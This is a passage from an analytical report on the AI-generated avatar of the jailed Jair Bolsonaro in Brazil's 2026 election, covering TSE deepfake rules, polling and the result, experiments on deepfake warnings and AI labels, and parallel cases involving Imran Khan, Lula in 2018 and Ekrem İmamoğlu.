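On 7 September, Brazil's Independence Day, Flávio Bolsonaro was the last speaker at a rally on Avenida Paulista in São Paulo. Correio da Manhã's *Flávio Bolsonaro mira Lula e Moraes em ato de 7 de Setembro* (2026) lists more than a dozen speakers but no avatar. São Paulo's governor, Tarcísio de Freitas, called Flávio the "heir" to his father's political legacy. Flávio promised his father an amnesty and said they would walk up the ramp of the presidential palace together. The rally drew about 28,500 people at its peak, compared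 with 42,200 at the equivalent rally in 2025.

Jair Bolsonaro's absence was a problem for the campaign, but the amnesty promise also made it useful. His son was offering to free him, and so had a reason to remind supporters that his father was locked up. He did not need an avatar on stage to do that.

Television was a different task because many viewers disliked the Bolsonaros. Only four presidential candidates qualified for free slots on television and radio, and in July Flávio was on course to get 20% less airtime than Lula, O Popular reported. A controversy known as the "Dark Horse" case had cost him the support of two parties, União Brasil and PP, and he was seeking an alliance with a third, Republicanos, to make up the difference.

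Flávio Bolsonaro's first programme, in late August, courted women. They had been decisive for Lula in 2022 and had reservations about the Bolsonaros' movement, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula diz que enfrenta poderosos e Flávio Bolsonaro busca voto feminino* (2026). Even Michelle Bolsonaro, the family's best-known woman, was due to play only a "discreet" part in the debut, alongside the running mate, Alfredo Gaspar, according to Sabóia's *Os pontos que serão trabalhados na estreia do horário eleitoral de Flávio* (2026).

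An avatar of Jair Bolsonaro would have been an odd choice for these viewers. According to Jornal do Tocantins, PL members worried in November 2025 that closeness to Bolsonaro could put voters off some candidates, and they thought Flávio's surname would hurt him more than being Bolsonaro's nominee would hurt Tarcísio.

The style of the advertisements did not suit an avatar either. Both campaigns borrowed from documentaries and news reports. Thiago Guimarães, quoted in Jornal de Brasília's *Rivais na política, Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro fazem escolhas estéticas semelhantes* (2026), said campaigns do this to seem credible when people trust very little. A video that has to begin with a disclosure that it is artificial would work against that aim.

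These were the campaign's most visible events and programmes. Supporters could use the same software to make their own avatars of Bolsonaro and share them in private WhatsApp groups, where journalists and the TSE cannot easily count them.

### AI content after the ruling

It is unclear how the TSE resolved its backlog of AI cases before the vote, so there is little evidence of how strictly it applies its new definition of a deepfake.

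It is still unclear how plausible a video has to be to count as a deepfake. *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake e livra PL de punição* (Coura, 2026) reports that the majority wanted a deepfake to have a degree of both realism and verisimilitude. Realism describes how a video looks, while verisimilitude could mean that the event itself must be believable. If so, Lindbergh Farias's video of politicians playing football might escape the ban however lifelike the players were, because few voters would believe the match took place. A lifelike video of a politician endorsing his own son would meet both criteria.

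Flávio's online advertising raised a different problem in the last week. *Flávio Bolsonaro turbina anúncios na Meta com suspeita de uso irregular* (Fonseca, 2026) reports that his campaign ran more than half a million reais' worth of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram on 20 October. On 22 and 23 October, the campaign also ran videos aimed at individual neighbourhoods of São Paulo. In one, a presenter standing next to Flávio told viewers that he wanted to talk to "you who live in Higienópolis", and other versions named Brooklin or Grajaú.

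Fonseca reported a suspicion that the campaign had used AI irregularly in its advertisements. AI would be an obvious way to adapt one real recording for dozens of neighbourhoods, because software can insert each place name in the presenter's voice and adjust his lips to match.

If the campaign did make the neighbourhood videos this way, their legality would depend more on their dates than on whether they met the definition of a deepfake. The TSE's blackout on new AI content for the runoff began on 22 October, and Flávio appeared in the videos, so even a label would not have made them lawful.

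The deepfake ban could also apply, because the videos were electoral advertising and looked real, and changing a place name would alter a living person's voice. But the change would mislead hardly anyone about anything important, since it matters little if a viewer in Grajaú believes that the presenter recorded the district's name himself. A strict judge could still punish these videos more easily than the convention avatar, even though the avatar attributed a whole speech to someone who had not given it.

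A judge would first need to know whether the campaign had used AI. The judge could order the campaign to explain how it made the videos, but if the order came only a few days before a runoff, voting could end before the court had an answer.

### The result

Flávio came first on 4 October with about 47% of the valid votes to Lula's 45%, a lead of 2.2 million votes. Lula won the runoff on 25 October by 51.79% to 48.21%, a margin of more than four million votes. He was the first first-round runner-up to win a presidential election since the military dictatorship ended in 1985, according to *Lula da Silva gana las elecciones presidenciales en Brasil tras una remontada* (Sandoval, 2026).

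Flávio refused to concede. As of 26 October, he was asking for the election to be annulled because a Supreme Court justice had extended voting by two hours. Lula's campaign had requested the extension after problems with transporting voters. In his victory speech, Lula called for stronger digital regulation and said that Brazil had defeated foreign interference through digital platforms, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026).

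### Did the polls move after the convention?

The best comparison would be two polls by the same institute, taken just before and just after 25 July. Different institutes select and question people differently, so a gap between their results may not reflect a change of opinion.

The polling company Quaest found that Flávio's support recovered around the time of the convention. Its chief executive, Felipe Nunes, attributed this to Flávio's reconciliation with Michelle and to an STF decision, according to Verenicz's *Quaest* (5 August 2026). The company's next poll, on 10–13 August, had Lula at 38% and Flávio at 31% in the first round, according to Terra's *Quaest* (2026).

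The BTG Pactual/Nexus series is less favourable to Flávio. It had him at 34% on 13 July, and a later headline, linked from Terra's *Impedido de participar da campanha, Bolsonaro poderá ser substituído por um avatar* (2026), reported that he was slipping while Lula kept his runoff lead. If the interviews for that later poll took place before the convention, it cannot show any effect of the avatar. Even if they took place afterwards, the two series would only show that Flávio's support was not clearly moving in one direction.

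### Why the avatar's effect is hard to isolate

Nunes's explanation illustrates the main difficulty. Michelle made peace with Flávio in a video that the PL showed at the same convention as the avatar. A poll taken afterwards measures the effect of the whole convention and of everything else that happened before the interviews. Several other events could have moved voters in those weeks:

- Argentina's president, Javier Milei, used his speech at the convention to call Lula a "convict" and insult Moraes, Correio da Manhã (2026) reported.
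- Donald Trump's tariffs on Brazilian goods had become a campaign issue. In a Datafolha poll, 52% of respondents saw them as support for Flávio's campaign, which could attract some voters and repel others.
- The Federal Police were investigating Lula's son Fábio Luís over suspected influence peddling and corruption. His lawyers denied any wrongdoing.
- The PT held its own convention on 2 August and nominated Lula.
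- Moraes demanded an explanation of the avatar on 28 July. Supporters who resented the order may have reacted to the judge rather than to the video.

Later events make it even harder to link the avatar to the October result. By early September, leaked messages between Moraes and Daniel Vorcaro, the founder of the failed Banco Master, had caused a crisis at the STF, and speakers at the Avenida Paulista rally used them against Moraes.

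The size of the polls is another limit. Datafolha's *Intenção de voto para presidente* (2026), a typical national survey, interviewed 2,004 people in 139 municipalities. Its margin of error was two points for the whole sample and five points among evangelicals. For a candidate at around 31%, the difference between two polls of this size has to be almost three points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Detecting a one-point change would require about 16,000 interviews in each poll.

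The runoff was so close that an ordinary poll could have missed a shift large enough to decide it. Flávio would have won if slightly more than two million of Lula's voters, less than two per cent of the valid votes, had switched to him.

The avatar is still unlikely to have had an effect that large. Voters already knew from the July letter whom Jair Bolsonaro supported, and people who watch a party's convention on its own YouTube channel tend to be supporters already. If one voter in five saw the clip and it won over one in a hundred of them, Flávio would have gained 0.2 points, far too little to show up in a poll or reverse the result. News coverage probably reached more people than the livestream, but it also mentioned the court cases.

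The timing does not suggest that the avatar had an effect either. Flávio's biggest gain came between Quaest's mid-August poll and the first round, when he rose from 31% to about 47%. Some of that increase occurred because official results exclude blank and spoiled ballots, and undecided voters have to choose a candidate or drop out of the count. The rest came weeks after the convention, during the official campaign. Lula then overtook him in the three weeks between the two rounds.

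The closest available evidence of what voters thought of the video is a more general Quaest question about AI in election campaigns. *Maioria dos eleitores rejeita uso de IA em campanhas, aponta Quaest* (O Dia, 2026), published three weeks after the convention, reported that most voters rejected its use and only 21% were in favour. This suggests that the avatar could have lost Flávio some goodwill. However, people who dislike AI in campaigns may have been thinking of fake scandals rather than a labelled endorsement, and may have voted for him anyway.

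## Does telling viewers that a likeness is AI-made remove its influence?

In most experiments, warning viewers about a synthetic video weakens its influence but does not remove it. Telling people only that AI produced a policy argument hardly changes how persuasive they find it. Telling viewers that AI produced a candidate's own advertisement can make them trust the candidate less.

Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign reportedly thought the disclosure at the start of the avatar video was enough to make it legal. Mandatory labels protect voters best if people can disregard a video they know is synthetic. Psychologists have tested whether people can do this mostly by using invented people and false accusations, so the results apply only cautiously to a father's endorsement of his son.

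### Do warned viewers still rely on a fake video?

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports the most direct test. In the first two experiments, Americans watched a 60-second clip of John Carter, an invented local official, who seemed to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. The researchers had swapped the speaker's face for another actor's. A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

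Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), where 0 meant "impossible to say". They also explained their answers. The second experiment, with 275 people, compared two kinds of warning:

| What participants watched | Mean guilt rating | Thought him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Clip with the confession drowned out | −0.29 | 10.4% |
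| Deepfake without a warning | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake after a reminder that deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake after a warning about this particular video | 0.62 | 47.1% |

The specific warning removed about three-fifths of the deepfake's effect on the guilt rating. The warned group still rated Carter's guilt 0.6 standard deviations higher than the control group did, a difference psychologists usually call medium-sized. In the first experiment, with 175 people, the same gap was 0.96 standard deviations.

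Disbelief in the warning explains only part of this. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned participants agreed that the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still relied on the confession to conclude that Carter was guilty.

The third experiment used newer technology and a less serious offence. Clark and Lewandowsky showed 223 people in Britain a two-minute video of an invented vegan influencer who confessed to eating meat. They generated the video from a single three-minute recording of an actor. Without a warning, 87.5% of those who watched the deepfake believed the confession because of the video. With a specific warning, 56% did. The experiment had no comparison group without the confession, so it cannot show how much of the video's effect remained after the warning.

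The setting may have inflated these results. Participants had to judge an invented person in an invented fake, and the researchers could not rule out that some lost track of what counted as evidence. Participants also had almost no other information about that person, whereas a voter who sees a fake confession by a real politician can draw on years of it.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two UK experiments that gave participants more context and used much larger samples, with 1,250 people in each. Everyone read a briefing about a hit-and-run accident. All but a control group then watched an AI-generated witness accuse an invented politician of being the driver. The clip lasted just under a minute, close to the length of the PL's video.

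Before watching the clip, some viewers read that it had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false". They rated the politician less guilty than unwarned viewers did, but still significantly more guilty than the control group did. The warning explained about 13% of the variation in guilt scores in the first experiment and 6% in the second, after the researchers controlled for the other factors they had varied.

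In the second experiment, Spearing and colleagues also varied the witness's reputation. One voiceover introduced her as a respected doctor, and another as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The bad reputation and the warning together cut the video's effect by only about half, compared with the video of the respected doctor shown without a warning.

Studies of real politicians have had similar results. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants watched either a genuine political speech or a manipulated one. The American fake showed Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, sympathising with the Capitol rioters, and the Dutch one showed a moderate Christian Democrat attacking immigrants.

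Viewers found the fakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but still thought worse of the politicians afterwards. A fact-check made the fakes even less believable but did not restore viewers' opinions of the politicians. Opinions fell most among people who had supported the politician, and the effect had largely faded by the end of the week. If reactions to the avatar faded as quickly, few would have lasted the ten weeks from the convention to the first round.

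### Does an AI label make a message less persuasive?

Those warnings told viewers that a video was fake, and sometimes that it was probably false, but a campaign's label usually states only how the content was made. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared label wordings in two experiments with 7,579 Americans, who saw social media posts containing misleading AI-generated images.

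In the first experiment, labeling a post "AI-Generated" reduced belief in its claims by 0.14 standard deviations compared with no label, and labeling it "Manipulated" reduced belief by 0.27. The PL's avatar called itself a simulation made with AI, so its disclosure was closer to the "AI-Generated" label.

Labels have even less effect on arguments about policy, judging by three experiments that compared an AI label with no label:

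- Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written case for one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes.
- Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed a representative sample of 3,861 British adults a news-style article about a universal basic income.
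- Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies.

| Experiment | Measure of support for the policy | Difference the AI label made |
|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | 0 to 100 | +0.11 |
| Wang and colleagues | 5-point scale | −0.02 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 0 to 100 | +0.06 |

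All three differences are so small that chance could easily explain them. The messages did persuade people, moving support by almost 10 points on average in the American experiment and by 12.6 points with the unlabelled chatbot. Participants also noticed the labels, since about 98% of those who saw the chatbot's label remembered it afterwards.

Wang and colleagues found that readers rated the labelled article 0.16 points less accurate on a five-point scale but supported the policy just as much. They suggest that support for a policy depends on stable political views, which a single article rarely changes. Most Brazilians had firm opinions of Jair Bolsonaro long before July 2026, so a label on one video probably had little chance of changing them.

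A more informative notice clearly reduced persuasion in the chatbot experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and an order to conceal its purpose. This group's attitudes moved by only 6.3 points. Its members also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it. The AI label alone had no such effect, probably because nearly everyone had already realised they were talking to a machine.

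The PL would have achieved little by announcing that its video aimed to persuade people, since nobody at a party convention would doubt it. But viewers could not easily tell who wrote the speech or whether Jair Bolsonaro had approved it. It was four days before his lawyers denied that he had authorised the video. A notice naming the author and saying that Bolsonaro had not approved the text would have told viewers something new. It might have weakened the endorsement more than the word "simulation" did, although none of these experiments tested such a notice.

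### Does the label hurt the candidate instead?

In 2024, researchers at New York University showed about a thousand people political advertisements by fictional candidates. Viewers found a candidate less trustworthy and less appealing if the advertisement carried an AI disclaimer, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. When the advertisement attacked an opponent, the disclaimer hurt the candidate who had paid for the advertisement. "We saw AI labels hurt candidates that use generative AI," said Scott Brennen, whose team ran the study, in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024).

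A study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants used material more like the PL's avatar. It compared two versions of an advertisement for an invented mayoral candidate, both with the same script. One showed a real performance, and the other used AI to generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Different groups watched each version with or without a disclaimer and recorded their reactions moment by moment.

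Approval fell sharply when the disclaimer appeared, even on the version without AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. Disclaimers in large type reduced trust, while many viewers did not notice those in small type. People familiar with the technology reacted less strongly. The association had an interest in the result because its members make such advertisements and must follow the disclosure laws. Its director of advocacy used the findings to criticise those laws.

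American consultants seem to share the Bolsonaro campaign's confidence in disclosure. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that 20% of Republican consultants considered it ethical to make a whole advertisement with AI without telling the public, while 68% considered it ethical with disclosure. Among Democratic consultants, the share rose from 11% to 56%. Voters may react quite differently, because disclosure can be what first makes them suspicious.

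These results do not necessarily contradict the policy experiments. A reader can distrust the author of an argument for paying student-athletes and still find the argument convincing. A candidate's advertisement promotes the candidate, so distrust of the candidate also makes the advertisement less persuasive. It may also matter whether the label is new information. People who talk to a chatbot already know it is a machine, but people who watch a candidate speak usually assume they are watching a recording.

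If the AI label on the Bolsonaro video did any harm, it probably harmed Flávio most, since the video promoted his candidacy. The harm was likely smaller among the delegates in the hall than among undecided voters who saw the clip online. The delegates had already chosen their side, and they had a sympathetic explanation for the use of AI because their leader could not attend.

### Are a face and voice more persuasive than the same words?

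Older research gives little reason to expect that the avatar's speech would have been much less persuasive if the PL had printed it in a leaflet or had someone read it aloud. In 2021, Chloe Wittenberg and her colleagues at MIT compared political videos with text versions. "Watching video is not much more persuasive than reading text," her co-author David Rand told MIT News. The team distinguished between whether people believe an event really happened and whether it changes their minds (Hendrix, 2021, in *Researchers*). Video may do much more to convince people that the event happened.

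Later experiments with synthetic material have mostly supported this. Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, presented invented political scandals to 443 people as homemade deepfake videos, synthetic audio or text. Some deepfakes reduced the share of participants who said they would vote for the politician by up to 20%, and some viewers formed false memories of the scandals. But the videos were not consistently more effective than text. Participants saw only one or two deepfakes, as PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* points out, whereas a real campaign could repeat the message for weeks.

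A larger American study reached a similar result on credibility. Its 5,750 participants either watched fabricated videos of public officials or received the same kind of misinformation as audio or text headlines. The videos fooled people, but no more than the other formats did, according to PoliSciData's *Deepfakes Fool Voters*.

Video's advantage over text can depend on the subject. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, showed 982 Americans misleading text, AI-generated still images or real videos taken out of context. Video was more credible and engaging than text when the subject was Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but not when it was the disappearance of flight MH370. Bolsonaro's imprisonment is more like the Ukraine case because it is current and divisive, so video may have had some advantage. However, the experiment used real footage rather than AI-generated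 video like the avatar.

Synthetic video may not be the format that moves viewers most. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), a study of methods for research on international relations, compared an AI-generated video with a long text, the same kind of text with AI images, and a short summary. The video did not produce the strongest emotional response, although the researchers had expected it to. In *Sounding Trustworthy* (2025), a small experiment with 150 people, participants trusted AI-generated political audio more than AI-generated video or images, and less realistic material made them more sceptical. A cloned voice over old photographs might therefore have worked at least as well for the PL as a video avatar.

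Laboratory comparisons don't measure video's likely advantage in attracting an audience, because researchers make sure that every participant receives the message. Outside an experiment, people choose what to watch and journalists choose what to cover. The video of a speaking Bolsonaro attracted foreign reporters and led to two court cases, which a leaflet with the same hundred words probably would not have done. The avatar's format may have mattered more for the size of its audience than for its effect on each viewer.

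### Deception, endorsement and mobilisation

The results for John Carter's fake confession don't apply directly to Bolsonaro's avatar. Carter's confession was the only evidence against him, so a viewer who knew it was fake had no good reason to rely on it. But Jair Bolsonaro did support his son Flávio, as his July letter had shown, so a viewer who knew the avatar was synthetic and still concluded that he backed Flávio would have been right.

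An avatar like this one could affect voters in three ways, and the evidence on each is very uneven.

The warning experiments are best at measuring **false belief**. Here the main risk was that viewers would think Jair Bolsonaro had recorded or approved the speech. The disclosure addressed whether he had recorded it, but not whether he had approved it. It also came from the avatar, whereas the warning in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments appeared to come from a social media platform. The researchers suggest testing whether people's trust in a warning depends on who gives it.

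Spearing and colleagues also hypothesize that warnings may be more effective when a deepfake clearly contradicts what a well-known person has said or done. The avatar repeated Bolsonaro's known position, so there was less to correct. If they are right, a label would also have done less to make people doubt this message than it would have for, say, a fake Bolsonaro endorsing Lula.

**Transfer of support** occurs when a voter who trusts a leader comes to support the leader's chosen successor. This was the PL's main purpose. The most valuable audience was the roughly one-quarter of Jair's 2022 voters who did not yet back Flávio in July. None of the experiments described here measured how far an AI likeness could win over such voters. The policy experiments measured support for an idea, and the deepfake experiments with real politicians tested whether a damaging video harmed the person in it.

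The accusation against the invented driver is partly comparable to the avatar's endorsement, because a synthetic person's words changed what viewers thought of someone else. The respected doctor had more influence than the witness with fraud convictions, so by analogy the avatar could have been most effective among voters who already trusted Jair. But the warning also reduced the doctor's influence by more, so a label could have reduced the avatar's influence most among those same voters. An endorsement also differs from an eyewitness report, because the doctor's word matters only if she saw the accident, while Jair's preference for his son can matter to followers who know that a computer generated the video.

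**Mobilisation** means getting people who already support a candidate to do more, such as share videos, volunteer, donate or persuade their relatives. It suits the convention audience better than persuasion does. Mobilisation has less room to raise turnout in Brazil than in many countries, because voting is compulsory for most adults.

The closest experiment is by Wittenberg and colleagues, who asked people how likely they were to share, like or comment on a post. The "AI-Generated" label reduced belief in the post but made no significant difference to any of these intentions. Party members might likewise share a clip they know is synthetic because they enjoy it or agree with it. But the participants reported only what they intended to do, and the posts were misleading images on a wide range of subjects, so the experiment cannot show whether a labelled avatar makes supporters work harder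 for a campaign.

Evidence from real elections does not fill these gaps. *Don't Panic Yet*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that people have exaggerated the effect of generative AI on elections, because social, economic and personal circumstances influence votes more than AI content does. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, agree that the predicted catastrophe did not occur in the 2024 American election, but think researchers have too little data for firm conclusions. Their caution is easier to defend for a single video, since even a good estimate of AI's overall effect would not show how much that video influenced voters.

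The relevant Brazilian data are also indirect. Quaest's August survey found that most voters disliked AI in campaigns, but it did not compare people who had seen the avatar with people who had not.

A better test would recruit people who voted for Jair Bolsonaro in 2022 but were unsure about his son, and randomly assign them to five groups. One would watch the labelled avatar, another would watch the same video without a label, and a third would read the speech as a party statement. A fourth would read Jair's July letter, and a fifth would see nothing. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the label's effect, and comparing the avatar with the letter would show whether the video added anything to an endorsement voters already knew about. Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, or roughly 8,000 in all, to reliably detect a five-point difference in voting intention. They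 would also need to ask whether participants thought Jair had approved the speech, because a voter could remember the AI label and still be wrong about that.

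## Who else has campaigned through an AI likeness or from detention?

At least two other parties had played a jailed leader's synthetic voice to his supporters before the PL did. Imran Khan's party did so in Pakistan in December 2023, and Ekrem İmamoğlu's in Türkiye in March 2025. Both parties presented the words as the prisoner's own, whereas Jair Bolsonaro's lawyers said he had not authorised his avatar. In a 2018 Brazilian case that did not involve AI, Lula supported a presidential candidate from prison, and the TSE let his party broadcast his image and voice.

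### Imran Khan's cloned voice

Khan's party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), held an online rally on the night of 17 December 2023, less than two months before a general election. Khan, Pakistan's prime minister from 2018 to 2022, had been in jail for four months. The authorities had barred PTI from public rallies, and state censors had banned Khan from radio and television after his arrest that May set off riots, according to DW's *Pakistani ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI 'voice clone' from jail* (2023).

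Khan's party, PTI, streamed five hours of speeches on Facebook, X and YouTube, ending with a four-minute message in an imitation of his voice. According to Dawn's *Ex-PM Imran uses AI voice clone to campaign from jail* (2023), Khan sent a shorthand script through his lawyers, and the party expanded it in his speaking style. An ElevenLabs tool then turned the text into audio, which the party played over old footage and photographs, with genuine clips of his speeches at the beginning and end. In the message, Khan complained that PTI could not hold rallies and that its people were being kidnapped, and he urged supporters to vote in large numbers.

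A caption appeared at intervals, describing the audio as the "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes". Unlike the PL's disclosure, it identified where the words came from, but it left some doubt about who had written what. Azhar Mashwani, who handled social media for Khan, said that Khan had provided a written message, according to Dawn's *PTI blazes a trail with novel use of artificial intelligence* (2023). If the party expanded a shorthand script, some of the sentences were not his. Speechwriters do the same for other politicians, but a free politician reads the draft before delivering it. It is unclear whether Khan saw the final text.

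The rally had more than 4.5 million views across the three platforms. One listener in Lahore told Dawn that the voice was not very convincing and that the grammar was strange, although he gave the party credit for trying.

The internet monitoring group NetBlocks recorded seven hours of restrictions on social media that night and said they were consistent with earlier censorship aimed at Khan. The telecommunications regulator said it was investigating, and the information minister said he knew nothing about it. If the government was responsible, it was trying to stop people from watching any of the rally, not just the part with the cloned voice.

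Fortune (2024) reported that PTI continued to make AI videos after the rally, using Khan's notes and written scripts. On 10 February 2024, two days after the election, Khan's X account posted a victory speech about a minute long. According to 24 News HD's *AI-generated PTI video has Imran Khan claiming victory in elections* (2024), it was the party's fourth AI video and combined a real clip from the previous year with a synthetic voice. The video carried a disclaimer, according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. In the speech, Khan rejected his rival Nawaz Sharif's claim of victory and urged supporters to defend the result.

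Khan's conviction had disqualified him from standing. Nover reported for GZERO Media that Khan spent months asking people to vote for independent candidates allied with his party. Like Bolsonaro, he was supporting other people's candidacies.

Khan risked little by admitting that the words were his, because he was already in a cell and his party openly reported that he had sent out notes. For Bolsonaro, however, a caption reading "based on his notes" would have amounted to admitting that he had breached his house arrest.

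Khan's case also shows the danger of forged messages, which had worried some PL members. Around election day in Pakistan, people shared an audio clip in which Khan appeared to announce that PTI would boycott the vote, according to BOOM (2024), an Indian fact-checking site. PTI did not boycott it, and candidates aligned with the party won the most seats. Supporters who have heard official messages in a cloned voice have less reason to suspect another one, and a prisoner cannot quickly go on camera to deny it. Forgeries were still appearing in November 2026, when The Express Tribune's *Viral visuals of Imran Khan meeting his lawyers in Adiala jail* (2026) identified pictures of a supposed prison meeting as AI-generated.

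### Lula's campaign from prison in 2018

Lula was in prison when the PT nominated him for president in 2018, and Jair Bolsonaro, who was also a candidate, complained to the TSE about Lula appearing in advertisements. Lula had been in custody in Curitiba since April, serving a sentence of 12 years and one month for corruption and money laundering. The judge supervising his sentence had refused to let him record campaign videos, so an actor read out a letter from him at the party's convention in August.

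The TSE then made a series of decisions about his candidacy and the use of his image:

- **1 September:** The court refused to register Lula by six votes to one, because Brazil's Clean Record Law makes people ineligible once a panel of judges has convicted them of certain crimes. By five votes to two, it also gave his coalition ten days to replace him and barred him from campaigning until it did, including through advertising on television and the internet, the TSE (2018) reported.
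- **Early September:** The party Novo complained that the coalition was still running unlawful advertising, in the case recorded in TSE's *Representação nº 0601049-91.2018.6.00.0000* (2018). Justice Carlos Horbach suspended the advertisements.
- **15 September:** Justice Sérgio Banhos declined to decide whether Lula could record messages in prison.
- **18 September:** The full court unanimously rejected Bolsonaro's complaint about two broadcasts in which Lula appeared as a supporter.

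Bolsonaro's lawyers argued that the broadcasts, shown on 6 and 8 September, used all their airtime to glorify Lula. By then the court had refused Lula's registration, but the coalition had not yet replaced him with Fernando Haddad, its candidate for vice-president. The advertisement opened with Lula speaking and expressly identified him as a supporter of Haddad.

According to the TSE's *Rejeitados recursos de Bolsonaro contra propagandas eleitorais de Alckmin e Haddad* (2018), the justices held that Lula still had the right to support his political allies after losing his candidate registration, and that denying him this right would have amounted to banishment. The deputy electoral prosecutor, Humberto Jaques, agreed that nobody in Brazil, "whoever it may be", is excluded from electoral advertising.

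The ruling separated Lula's role as a candidate from his role as a supporter, but it did not give him a way to record anything new. Lula and his coalition had asked the TSE to recognise his right to record audio and video for Haddad's broadcasts, arguing that he still had full political rights because his conviction was not final. In TSE's *Petição nº 0601207-49.2018.6.00.0000* (2018), Banhos accepted that the coalition had a right to airtime and Lula a right to free expression, but said that only the judge supervising the sentence could decide what he did in prison. The PT could therefore show Lula, but only in material it already had.

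An avatar could have filled that gap, but the 2018 rules for broadcast advertising made this difficult. According to a decision by the TSE (2018), they limited supporters to 25% of each programme or spot and banned montage, computer graphics, cartoons and special effects. The ban on computer graphics would probably have covered a synthetic Lula. A 46-second endorsement like Jair Bolsonaro's would also have needed a programme of just over three minutes to stay within the 25% limit.

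The limit was meant to keep attention on the candidate. In a complaint to the TSE (2018) about a broadcast on 13 September, opponents argued that Haddad had become a mere narrator of Lula's achievements. They claimed that Haddad seemed to be supporting Lula, not the other way round, which left voters unsure who was running. Flávio Bolsonaro faced a similar difficulty in 2026, because the more his campaign featured his father, the less room it had to present Flávio as a leader himself.

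The September 2018 ruling gives some support to the PL's position, since it allowed a party to use the image and voice of an ineligible prisoner. But Lula's conviction was still open to appeal, whereas Bolsonaro's was final and had stripped him of his political rights. The TSE was also considering what a party could broadcast, while Moraes was setting conditions for someone serving a sentence. The ruling therefore helps a party that wants to show old footage more than it helps a prisoner who wants to send a new message.

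Haddad's campaign also provides some evidence that a jailed leader can transfer support without AI. He polled in single figures in August 2018, when many voters still expected Lula to run, but won 29% in the first round. He lost the runoff to Bolsonaro with about 45%. The PT's organisation and opposition to Bolsonaro also helped him, among other things, but voters did not need a new recording of Lula to learn whom he supported.

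### Ekrem İmamoğlu's AI voice

The closest case from 2025 and 2026 is Ekrem İmamoğlu, the elected mayor of Istanbul and main rival of Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. İmamoğlu went to jail on 23 March 2025, the same day the Republican People's Party (CHP) nominated him for president, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *X restricts access to jailed Istanbul mayor's account*. He denies the corruption charges against him and 406 other defendants. Human Rights Watch (2026) considers the charges politically motivated.

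Six days after İmamoğlu's arrest, the CHP held a huge rally in Istanbul and played a speech in an AI copy of his voice. The speech included the line "They may try to stop me, but I trust in you," according to Hürriyet Daily News' *CHP holds massive rally in Istanbul*. The party showed footage of his past speeches on large screens, and the authorities made no statement about the rally, Shafaq News' *Turkiye* reported. The CHP's Istanbul head also read out a letter İmamoğlu had written in prison.

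İmamoğlu could evidently send political texts out of prison, so the cloned voice only changed how the audience received his message. Bolsonaro could not lawfully send such texts.

İmamoğlu was still using the technology in July 2026. Bianet's *İmamoğlu* (2026) reported on 14 July that he had posted an AI-voiced video on his social media account. In it, he complained that he faced 143 charges and a 4,000-page case file, but the court had set aside only seven or eight hours for his defence, including his lawyers' speeches and everyone's questions. This left him about three minutes per charge. He also expressed support for the CHP's leader, Özgür Özel. The PL showed its avatar of Bolsonaro 11 days later.

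The Turkish authorities have acted mainly against the channels that carry İmamoğlu's messages. In April 2025, a court blocked his main X account, which had 9.7 million followers. The authorities argued that he could not be managing the account himself while in detention, and that it therefore threatened public order. Moraes, by contrast, held Bolsonaro himself responsible for the July letter.

In June 2025, Istanbul's chief prosecutor went further and ordered the municipality to stop using pictures, videos and voice recordings of İmamoğlu, including on public transport, according to *Regime order goes out to clear images of jailed mayor Imamoglu* (Nazli, 2025). Of these cases, the order comes closest to banning a prisoner's likeness. But it applied to the municipality, so it did not obviously prevent the CHP from playing a cloned voice at a party event.

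A new order against İmamoğlu's YouTube channel and his campaign's X account became public on 16 July 2026, shortly after the AI-voiced video. It was the seventh ban on X accounts that he used (Nazli, 2026, *Turkey bans jailed Erdogan challenger Imamoglu’s latest YouTube and X accounts*). The authorities cited national security and public order and did not publicly identify any particular video or post (Stockholm Center for Freedom, 2026, *Turkey moves to block jailed Istanbul mayor’s YouTube channel and campaign account*). They had used the same grounds against his accounts before, so despite the timing, there is no good reason to think that the use of AI prompted the order.

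### Politicians who were free to speak

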